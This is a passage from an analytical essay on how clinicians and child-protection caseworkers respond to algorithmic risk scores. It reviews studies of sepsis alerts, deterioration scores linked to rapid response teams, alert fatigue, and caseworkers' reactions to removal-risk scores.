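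The absence of an alert is harder to interpret during a patient's first hour in hospital. Epic advises against using the score in that hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine test, isn't available, so a doctor can't rely on the absence of an alert during that time. Because of this advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases at the four sites.

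The figures also depend on how researchers decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. If an alert prompts a worried doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to be counted as a case and the alert as correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change when the new model went live, which suggests that this effect was small, but all four sites had already been using the older model's alerts.

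According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Muting repeated alerts

The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

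Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious problem when they tested the new model hour by hour. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran without showing anyone its scores. They used the general version of the model and an alert threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. When they judged the model once per patient, as most studies do, its AUROC was 0.86 and it gave six false alerts for every true one. When they compared patients at each hour of their stay, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated an eight-hour mute, it fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

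The first drop comes partly from a flaw in judging the model once per patient. This method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the entire stay if the patient never developed sepsis. It therefore ignores a false alert on Monday if the patient developed sepsis on Thursday, even though a nurse had to respond to the alert.

The second drop has to do with timing. Suppose a patient arrives at eight in the morning and sets off an alert, and the doctor finds no sepsis. At two in the afternoon he gets worse and his score jumps, but the mute lasts until four. In the Boston data, nearly 14% of scores in the first two hours were above the threshold, compared with 2% or 3% later on, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. The mute would therefore often have been on during the hours when sepsis was most likely to start.

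The study probably shows the model at its worst, because nobody had tuned it to the local patients. In Wong and colleagues' four systems, where hospitals had tuned it, the AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was between 0.75 and 0.85. The mute was also simulated. A real doctor who had examined the patient at eight would still know something about him at two, even without another alert. But she would need to know that the mute was on, because otherwise she couldn't tell a muted alert from a low score. A hospital could instead let a muted alert return if the score rises sharply.

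### TREWS: an alert that clinicians answered

Clinicians responded much better to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that it flagged 31,591 patients over two years at five hospitals, and that clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them. They did so within three hours for 73% of the alerts. Henry and colleagues put the response rate for most other systems between 6% and 45%. When clinicians judged a TREWS alert, they confirmed sepsis 38% of the time.

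These clinicians saw more than a probability. The alert appeared as an icon next to the patient's name, not as a pop-up. Clicking on it opened a page with the measurements the model had used, the estimated probabilities of severe sepsis and of death, and the status of the patient's treatment. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues held interviews, stars marked the measurements that had affected the score most. The software chose them by replacing each value with the average for all patients and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. Clinicians saw the stars but not the size of each effect. They could confirm the alert, dismiss it, or pause it until they knew more.

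Clinicians answered nearly all of the TREWS alerts even though only about 25% of the flagged patients met the developers' definition of sepsis, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the high response rate. The new Epic model had about the same share in Oregon and at Emory, though the comparison is rough because the definitions differ and TREWS caught 82% of cases, compared with the Epic model's 60%. It may have mattered more that TREWS prompted clinicians for an opinion and let them choose when to give it. The version at the interview hospital also sent an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, so clinicians could usually find something at the bedside.

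Clinicians confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only 5,388 of those patients met the definition of sepsis when the developers applied it afterwards. Clinicians did not confirm sepsis in 29% of the patients who met the definition and whose alerts they had judged. These figures could reflect both over-trust and under-trust in the same hospitals, but they don't establish either, because the definition is an automatic rule that makes mistakes. The page also asked whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so a doctor could rightly answer no about someone who developed it the next day. The developers had no measure of how many patients got antibiotics they didn't need.

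The response depended more on who received the alert than on the patient. When patients had sepsis, clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely than those on the wards to record a judgement within three hours, after adjustment for other factors. Clinicians who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were also 22% more likely to do so. Prompt responses were more common on the day shift. Clinicians were less likely to respond in units that had received many alerts over the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue, although busy units may have had less time for everything. Being over 70 was the only patient characteristic that clearly predicted a prompt judgement.

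The patient's characteristics mattered more once a clinician had opened the alert. Doctors were more likely to dismiss alerts on patients with sepsis who were younger, who lacked its main symptoms, or who were so ill that something else could explain their condition. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night. Dismissing an alert because the patient doesn't look septic would be reasonable if the model used only information the doctor already had. But the model used hundreds of measurements taken over time, and it is most likely to add useful information when a case is unusual.

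### Earlier antibiotics and lower mortality

When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. Azamfirei and colleagues describe a related analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis, in which prompt confirmation was associated with a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower after adjusting for differences between patients. They caution that other differences could explain some of this, because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond or not.

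A doctor confirms an alert because she thinks the patient has sepsis, and she orders antibiotics for the same reason. Patients whose doctors believed they had sepsis will therefore get antibiotics sooner than patients whose doctors didn't, even if the alert changed nobody's mind. The first group will also contain more of the textbook cases, which are easier to treat promptly. The developers adjusted for age, symptoms and severity, but they couldn't adjust for what a doctor noticed when she saw the patient. A trial that randomised which alerts appeared on the screen, as Ben-Michael and colleagues proposed for bail recommendations, could separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the doctor's own opinion.

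Researchers who produced these results also had a financial interest in them. Suchi Saria, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to a share of revenue under a licence with Bayesian Health, a company Saria founded, and Saria and the university own part of the company. Henry and Saria also co-wrote the paper on the TREWS interviews. This adds to the case for an independent trial, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

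### Nurses and doctors at the University of Pennsylvania

A system at the University of Pennsylvania had a different balance between misses and false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports a sensitivity of 26% and a specificity of 98%, meaning that the system caught about a quarter of the cases of severe sepsis and septic shock and wrongly flagged 2% of the other patients. If 3% of patients had either condition, about 29% of the alerts would be right. The absence of an alert would tell clinicians little, since it would lower the probability only from 3% to 2.3%.

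Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues surveyed the staff who received 362 of these alerts. Among those who answered, 30% of nurses said that the alert had changed how they managed the patient, but only 9% of providers did. (In American hospitals, "provider" covers doctors and others who can write orders, such as nurse practitioners.)

The 9% doesn't necessarily mean that doctors ignored the system. A doctor who had already started treatment would correctly report no change, and so would one who examined the patient and found that the alert was false. Nurses may have had more to change, because watching a patient more closely is a change in management for a nurse and needs no diagnosis. The survey measured only what people said they had done, so we can't tell from it whether the right patients had their care changed.

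### Whether clinicians need to understand the model

The TREWS interviews are the best-known evidence that doctors may follow a model they can't understand, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Henry and colleagues spoke to 13 physicians and seven nurses at a community hospital, all of whom had used the system for at least six months. None fully understood how it worked. Some thought it simply checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. They were curious, but didn't think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change what they did.

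The clinicians trusted the system because they had watched it work on patients they knew and because colleagues whose judgement they respected had recommended it. They also wanted to know which patients the developers had tested it on and whether those patients resembled their own. Most of this is information about the system's track record, not an explanation of a score. One emergency physician said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." The clinicians kept the final decision for themselves and relied on what they could see at the bedside.

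TREWS provided some explanation, so these interviews don't show that clinicians would do equally well without any. Busy clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars, but they could always check the list of measurements if an alert seemed odd. The interviewees had also kept using the system, so anyone who had given up on it for lack of an explanation would have been left out.

Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital, is a better test because it gave no reasons for its estimates. Its model estimated each emergency patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours. The designers had replaced the numerical score with coloured cards: red for high risk, orange for medium, yellow for low, and black for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis. The application also showed some laboratory results and the trend in risk. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched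 the cards from another part of the building. When a card turned red or black, a nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the senior emergency physician.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven of the physicians at least four months after the launch. The nurses liked the system and thought it accurate. The physicians trusted it less, and some said they needed to know why it had made a prediction. When physicians asked why a patient who looked well had a high score, the nurses couldn't tell them. Nurses were also uncomfortable calling about a patient with little in the chart, so they sometimes waited for more results, which used up some of the time the early warning was supposed to save.

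Duke's clinicians used Sepsis Watch, evidently without needing to understand its model. Even physicians who doubted a score said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. However, the sample was only 15 people, and four of them had helped design the system, which may have made the accounts more favorable.

One physician complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures for a patient, a call from Sepsis Watch followed about an hour later. They had ordered the cultures because an infection was possible, and concluded that the model was treating the order as strong evidence. Like the surgical doctor with the normal blood-pressure reading, the physician couldn't tell whether the call contained anything new. A line on the screen such as "main factor: blood culture ordered" would have settled the question.

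Physicians also asked Duke to tell them about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had caught. Like the TREWS users, they wanted a track record, but one that compared the system with themselves. This would have been more useful than a general accuracy figure, because an alert helps a doctor only when it's right and she would have been wrong.

Other studies have found more demand for explanations. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views on sepsis care. They found that a lack of transparency in the algorithms was one reason for distrusting warning systems, and one suggested remedy was to explain the content of the alert. But the complaint about transparency comes from only one of the studies, and it is part of a long list that includes false alarms, low precision, complexity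 and alert fatigue. The researchers don't say which of these mattered most.

The strongest support comes from CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration in general. It puts a green, yellow or red circle next to each patient's name, and clicking the circle shows the types of information behind it and how much each contributed. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribers who worked with CONCERN at two Boston-area hospitals. Many wanted to know what had turned a particular circle yellow. When asked how they would judge the system's accuracy, some said they would need to understand it better. Others needed less detail because they treated the circle as one fact among many.

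CONCERN makes its predictions from nurses' records, including how often they take vital signs and write notes, because nurses do more of both when a patient worries them. If a nurse tells a doctor she is worried and the circle then turns red, the alert probably reflects the same worry. A doctor who doesn't know how the score works could mistake it for independent confirmation. One general sentence about what goes into the score is enough to warn her, without any explanation of the individual patient's result.

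Clinicians judged CONCERN mainly by whether it agreed with them, trusting it more when the colour matched their own impression and less when it didn't. This is understandable but a poor test, because a system that always agreed with them would be useless. Some nurses also changed what they wrote in the record to try to make the colour reflect their concern. An explanation showing which entries raise the score could encourage this, which would make the score less independent of the nurses' own judgement.

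TREWS users may have felt less need for reasons than the Duke physicians because they could check alerts more easily. At their hospital, an alert came when there were already signs a doctor could go and verify. The Duke model tried to warn people before the patient looked ill, so a visit to the bedside might neither confirm nor rule out sepsis. In the chemical-plant experiments, people who could check an alarm rarely ignored it, even though nobody had told them why it sounded. Clinicians seem to want an explanation most when an alert arrives too early for anyone to confirm it. This is an inference from a few dozen interviews at different hospitals, and controlled experiments are needed to show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

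### Alert fatigue on the ward

Showing the reasons for an alert doesn't make it useful if it tells clinicians what they already know. Penn State's teaching hospital in Hershey used a sepsis alert based on fixed rules. It popped up whenever a provider opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria, and it listed the criteria the patient had met. The alert was fully transparent, although it gave no probability.

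For *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed the hospital's junior doctors about the sepsis alert. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful and 50 complained of alert fatigue. The 67 who were dissatisfied with the alert or a linked treatment guide could give more than one reason: 50 said the alert flagged patients who didn't have sepsis, and 46 said it flagged patients they were already treating. A third of those who knew the alert also got messages from nurses when it went off. Only 92 of the 673 doctors invited replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so dissatisfaction among all the junior doctors could be lower.

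Alerts about patients already under treatment are a separate complaint from false alarms. They are correct and add to the system's positive predictive value, but they have no benefit because the doctor has already acted. Raising the alert threshold wouldn't remove them, since the sickest patients have the highest scores and are often already being treated. An "already treating" button would deal with many of these alerts, and about a third of the dissatisfied doctors asked for one. Doctors could temporarily suppress the Penn State alert by recording a reason, but 36 of the 80 didn't know that.

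In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) looked at why hospitals keep alerts that their staff dislike. They interviewed 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and seven people who approve, design or maintain the hospital's pop-up alerts. The clinicians often gave sepsis alerts as an example of unhelpful ones. One said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Yet they accepted in principle that false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid missing something as serious as sepsis.

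Committee members described pressure to add alerts but not to remove them. A regulator or a safety team may ask why there was no alert when a patient comes to harm, but nobody asks why clinicians had to click through another hundred useless pop-ups. Some members also said that their colleagues didn't trust clinicians to remember what to do without an alert. Committees were reluctant to add new alerts, but they seldom changed or removed old ones, and staff tended to put off checking whether an alert still worked. A member of the information systems team considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

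As with the doctors on the imaginary surgical ward, the acceptance rate doesn't show whether clinicians accept the right alerts. The committee also doesn't have to deal with the other four interruptions in every five. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research at a large academic health system where pop-ups appeared about 53,000 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. Clinicians spent about five seconds on each one, too little time to think about the patient before closing the window.

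## Deterioration scores that summon a response team

A hospital can decide in advance what a high score will trigger, instead of relying on busy clinicians to answer an alert. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a small group trained in critical care that goes to patients who are getting worse on ordinary wards. Usually a nurse or doctor at the bedside has to call the team. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures of these teams to this reliance on individual staff to raise the alarm. If the software contacts the team directly, the response doesn't depend on ward staff believing the score, as it does with most sepsis alerts.

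### The Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas

The Epic Deterioration Index gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100. According to *The Hospitalist*, the score predicts any of four events: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published the details of the model's structure or training.

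In 2026, Nahass and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* on the index at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes from 31 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. When a score reaches 60, the start of the red band, the software sends an alert to the phones of the team on duty. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the text message gives the primary reason for the alert as well as the score.

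The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. The team evaluated 25.3% of them before the change and 37.5% after it, while in-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise sharply.

More than six in ten high-risk patients still had no team evaluation, so an automatic message evidently doesn't guarantee a visit. The software probably sent no message for some of them, such as those already receiving intensive care. For others, the team may have decided a visit was unnecessary.

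### Why mortality may have fallen

The study compares patients before and after the hospitals introduced the system, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the death rate. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for differences in patients' risk, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from a change in the mix of patients.

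Adjustment can't account for everything that might have lowered the death rate. The hospitals trained their staff and showed alerts in the electronic record as well as notifying the team. RWJBarnabas was also finishing its move to Epic's record system in 2024. If nurses began recording their assessments more fully, the index might have flagged less severely ill patients than before, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Deaths in hospital can also fall because more dying patients go home or to a hospice.

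The extra visits are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every hundred high-risk patients, the team evaluated about 12 more, and about three fewer died after adjustment. If the extra visits alone were responsible, roughly one in four of them would have had to save a life. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway could account for some of the benefit. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the result to a combination of training, awareness, alerts and notifications, and quotes a senior author of the study who credits "the partnership around the algorithm". Pennic's article claims that the study "proved" the effect of the notifications. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, claims only an association,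 which is as much as this design can support.

Patients with scores of 55 to 59 are a useful comparison group because they are nearly as ill as patients at 60 and are treated by the same staff, but their scores don't trigger a message to the team. If mortality fell as much among them as in the red band, training or a general improvement in care would be the likelier cause. A fall only in the red band would strengthen the case for the notifications, but that band includes patients far above 60, who might have gained more from better care in general. Some patients at 58 also later reach 60, so limiting the comparison group to those who never do would leave out patients who got worse.

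*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applies this idea more strictly to the same index, in a study of 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. It uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. These patients should be almost alike except for the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is good evidence of the alert's effect. The alert, which prompted a joint response by nurses and physicians, was associated with a 10.4 percentage point drop in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

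That study counts a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas was trying to bring the team to more patients. If a doctor and nurse deal with a problem themselves, the number of calls falls whether or not the patient is safer. As with sepsis alerts, the alert can also cause one of the events the index predicts, in this case by prompting a team call.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

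Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, routes its alerts through a person before they reach the ward. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the probability that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The system sends an alert at 8%, but the record system shows this as a score of 5, so a nurse who read the score as a percentage would underestimate the risk.

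*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser introduced deterioration scores at 21 hospitals. Kaiser first ran a pilot at two hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores on their screens. At the other 19, it hid the scores from hospital staff to prevent alert fatigue, and specially trained nurses monitored them remotely. When a patient's score reached the threshold, a remote nurse read the chart and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the physician. The physician could start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.

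Kaiser introduced the programme hospital by hospital between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals that had the system with hospitals still waiting for it, as well as with the year before it began. They calculated which patients at the waiting hospitals would have set off an alert, and adjusted for illness, differences between hospitals and trends over time. A general fall in mortality across Kaiser would therefore be much less likely to mislead them than in a simple before-and-after study. However, Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals, and chose the order of the other 16 for practical reasons.

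Among 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of reaching it where the system was running, compared with 20.4% where it wasn't. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system, or about one death fewer for every 26 such stays. The study counted deaths for 30 days, including those after discharge, so discharging dying patients sooner couldn't have produced the result.

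It is less clear how the programme saved lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments, vital-sign measurements or changes in care directives. Admissions to intensive care also fell by 6% among patients who never set off an alert, which suggests that something broader was changing at the hospitals. The researchers accept that a general change in hospital culture could explain the improvement.

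Earlier studies they cite are less encouraging. Kollef and colleagues ran a randomised trial of automated deterioration alerts and found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a moderate effect on mortality. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. They also found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions, and reported that ward nurses largely ignored the score.

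Later accounts of the Kaiser programme mainly describe how it runs. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* lists an evaluation by Martinez and colleagues at all 21 hospitals, with 11,723 cases and controls, and classes it as quality improvement work. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), published on the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's PSNet, reports that rapid response nurses must act on an alert within three hours and that their compliance has consistently been above 90%. Because nurses are required to act, that figure measures how well the organisation works and is weak evidence of whether they trust the score.

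### The judgement that remains

A fixed response moves several decisions away from the ward without removing them.

| Decision | RWJBarnabas | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| When to send an alert | At a score of 60 | At an 8% risk within 12 hours |
| Who receives it first | Rapid response team | Remote nurse |
| What can stop it | Rules in the software | Remote nurse's reading of the chart |
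| What to do for the patient | Clinicians at the bedside | Physician, after the rapid response nurse's assessment |

The people who set the threshold now make a choice that each recipient used to make. At RWJBarnabas, a committee from several professions chose the three colour bands after finding the alerts too sensitive. Kaiser's threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations. By the action-threshold formula, responding at a probability of 8% makes sense if the benefit of helping a real case is at least 11.5 times the burden of a needless response. Kaiser can use such a low threshold because the first response is only a nurse reading a chart, and each later step requires a further decision.

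RWJBarnabas also decided in advance when to suppress an alert. According to Pennic, the software sends no message if the patient is receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, describes a similar six-hour pause after each automatic page about a deteriorating patient. A patient can get worse during such a pause, a risk that Tuttle and colleagues found when they simulated muting sepsis alerts. Because a sepsis alert also starts the pause at RWJBarnabas, one that a doctor wrongly dismisses could keep the response team from hearing about the patient for six hours.

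At Kaiser, a remote nurse may decide whether to contact the hospital about an alert. Escobar and colleagues say the nurse reviews the chart and then contacts the hospital, whereas AHRQ PSNet says the nurse uses the review to decide whether to do so. If the nurse does filter alerts, normal readings in the chart are weak grounds for dismissing one, because the model has already used them. The nurse can add more by noticing an obvious error in the data or a doctor's note that explains an odd result.

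The team can set out without an explanation, but it still has to work out what is wrong when it arrives. The primary reason given in the RWJBarnabas text message may help the team decide where to look first. A Kaiser nurse can tell the team what worried her in the chart, which may be just as useful even if it didn't raise the score.

### Better scores for the patients at highest risk

Yesil's November 2026 blog post, *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, discusses a Danish study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. An earlier version of the study appeared as the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits*. The researchers used about two million admissions to 15 hospitals to compare predictions of death within 24 hours from NEWS and from a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical histories.

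In the preprint, the new model ranked patients better than NEWS, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.902. To judge whether this mattered, the researchers calculated net benefit, which counts the deaths a score correctly predicts and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The surgical doctor's gain of 46 units is the same kind of measure. At her 10% threshold, nine false alarms cancel out one true case, so her 16 true cases and 98 false alarms give a net benefit of about five true cases per thousand patients.

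On this measure, the published study found that machine learning added at most 1.9 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. The gain was 0.9 among patients with NEWS scores of 0 to 4, and 78.1 among those scoring 7 or more. The blog post's title is therefore overstated. The complex model was hardly better than NEWS in low-risk patients, but scoring those patients may still be useful. The study compared predictions in old records, so it can't show whether either score would change what staff do or whether patients survive.

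The gain is less than one patient in a hundred, even in the high-risk group. The Royal College of Physicians, which developed NEWS, already recommends that a team with critical care skills assess anyone who scores 7 or more on the current version of the score. In a hospital that follows this advice, a better model would be most useful for deciding which of these patients the team should see first.

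A more complex model does not always rank patients better. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and found that NEWS, the simpler score, outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index. RWJBarnabas may have gained more from sending a trained team than from its choice of score.

### The case against fixed responses

A mandatory response needs enough staff. AHRQ PSNet reports that Kaiser dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital to rapid response, in addition to the remote nurses whom all 21 hospitals share. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could do the same. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026) suggests that when hospitals set thresholds, they consider how much work their clinicians can take on as well as how accurate the alerts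 are. Otherwise, a threshold that looks sensible for one patient can produce more calls than the team can answer.

Alerts may harm patients who never set one off. Edelson and colleagues warn that false alarms can divert staff and beds from others who need them. Kaiser checked for this and found no rise in deaths among patients without alerts. Those patients left hospital slightly more slowly, with an adjusted discharge rate about 2% lower, which might be a small sign of diverted attention. If the fall in deaths is real, it outweighs this delay.

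On some visits, the team will find nothing to treat. If the model is well calibrated, 92 of every 100 patients who score exactly at Kaiser's threshold will not deteriorate within 12 hours. But a needless visit does little harm unless it leads to needless treatment. Intensive care admissions fell at Kaiser and didn't surge at RWJBarnabas, which is reassuring, though other treatments may still increase. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital before and after a system began relaying abnormal vital signs to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 to 147 in groups of similar size, so at least some of the extra treatment may have been worthwhile, though this was another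 before-and-after study.

Fixed responses also leave less room for the judgement of people who know the patient. RWJBarnabas chose to alert the response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor, partly to avoid delay. This prevents a nurse who doubts the alert from blocking a visit, but the team may set out without knowing that the nurse has just found a harmless cause for the abnormal reading. Phoning the nurse on the way would give the team that information.

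The standard early warning score left little room for the staff's clinical assessment, so Herlev Hospital in Denmark compared it with a version that included that assessment, in a trial registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The researchers later advised caution in using the new version for surgical patients.

Nurses' discretion to call the team matters most when the score is low. Kaiser's model misses about half of deteriorations, so a nurse who waits for an alert to call for help will often wait too long. At RWJBarnabas, staff were already calling the team to a quarter of high-risk patients before the automatic messages began. A hospital can require a response to every high score and still let any nurse call the team, however low the patient's score is.

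## Child-protection scores: what caseworkers and supervisors do with a number

A rapid response team can go to every patient above a threshold because a needless visit does little harm, but child-protection agencies have no first step that mild. Every year people report more than seven million American children for suspected abuse or neglect. An investigator may then visit the home, which can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, and agencies don't have enough investigators to visit everyone. In the Colorado counties where researchers have studied the decision most closely, a small team reads each report, often on the next working morning, and either "screens it in" for investigation or "screens it out". Families whose reports are screened out often never learn that anyone reported them.

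Some agencies give the team a score from 1 to 20 for each child, representing the probability that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. Software calculates the score once for each report, mainly from records of the family's earlier contact with child protection. It doesn't use the new report, and it doesn't monitor the child afterwards, as a hospital system monitors a patient. Every report gets a score because there is no alert threshold, so a 1 or a 2 is the equivalent of no alert in an alarm system.

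The surgical doctor's 14% was the probability of the thing she was looking for. A screening team wants to know whether an allegation describes harm that an investigation could stop, but the score gives the probability that the team's own agency will later remove the child from home. Grimon and Mills (2026) give examples in *Better Together?* of how much these can differ. A child whose family has no record would get a low score even if the report contained a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long record may get a high score even when the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's own files.

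### Caseworkers in Douglas County

Douglas County, Colorado, tested its score in a randomised trial that let only some teams see it, which Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) report in *Algorithms and Decision-making*. The county also let researchers record the teams' meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses what caseworkers said in the 41 meetings with usable recordings, which covered 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed them and reached a first assessment. Teams with access opened the score only after this, and were supposed to weigh it before making a final decision.

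The screen showed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted removal rate at each of the 20 scores. The rate was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The screen showed no reasons for the score. Everyone had received three hours of training, which covered where the data came from and explained that the model didn't use the current report. Some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

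Only some of the 207 reports had a score, because some teams had no access to the software and it didn't produce scores in time for reports that arrived after 5 p.m. Eiermann and colleagues don't say how many reports had scores, but the margin of error in their analysis of scores and decisions is consistent with roughly 60 to 120, assuming the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 20.

When the score matched the team's view, caseworkers said that it "makes sense" or "is nice" and went on to the next report. In the transcripts, nobody questioned a matching score. They trusted these scores too much, because the model doesn't take the new allegation into account, even when its score matches the team's view. If a team screens out a report and then sees a 2, the team learns that children with similar records seldom end up in foster care, but not whether it read the allegation correctly.

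Scores near the middle annoyed people. One team couldn't decide about a complicated report, so they opened the score and found an 8, which didn't help. A caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." Another called such scores "useless". The chart beside the dial showed what a 12 meant in percentages, but the caseworkers talked only about the number out of 20.

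Ignoring the percentages made the score harder to interpret. A 12 out of 20 sounds like a better-than-even chance of trouble, but even a 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal. The percentages would also have let a team set a threshold for action, such as investigating any doubtful report above 10%. No team did this, and the county had told them that no score required a particular decision. Still, the caseworkers had a point about middling scores, which describe a fairly ordinary reported child and so should barely change a team's estimate.

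### Explaining the score away

Caseworkers engaged most with scores that contradicted their own judgment. Some made a game of guessing the score before seeing it. One guessed 8, heard that it was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". When a score was surprising, the team usually looked for a flaw in the software instead of reconsidering its own decision.

Caseworkers often complained that the score relied too heavily on the past. One team screened out a report despite a score of 19 because the earlier problems "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Others blamed a single factor. In one case, the parents had been sober for two weeks, and caseworkers thought the score was high "probably because of the alcohol". They also pointed to information that wasn't available to the model. A team thought one score was too high because it counted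 old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight, and didn't account for the step-parent with whom the child was temporarily living.

Some of these are good reasons to override the score, since the model's data included neither the new report nor the fact, known to caseworkers, that a counsellor was already working with a family. But the data did include the earlier reports, so a team that lowers its estimate only because those reports are old may be adjusting for their age twice.

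Caseworkers were also wrong about what data the model used. One thought a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model had no data on parents' criminal records. The teams could see those records, so a team that assumed the score accounted for the charge would leave it out of the decision. A line on the screen reading "criminal records not included" would have prevented the mistake without any explanation of the individual score. But for the child with the step-parent, the team needed to know whose history had raised the score, which only an explanation of that case could have shown.

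Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse with important details missing. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker asked the others to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching, since nobody had ruled out abuse. In the second, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing the score of 20, a caseworker said they weren't comfortable, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open case so that they could investigate both reports together. In both cases the team did more than it had first planned, and across the whole trial, teams that had the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

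In both cases, the score gave someone a reason to reopen a discussion that the team had closed, even though it added no new facts about the child. Another team worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor might overturn its decision to screen out a report. That worry gives caseworkers a reason to follow a score even if they don't believe it.

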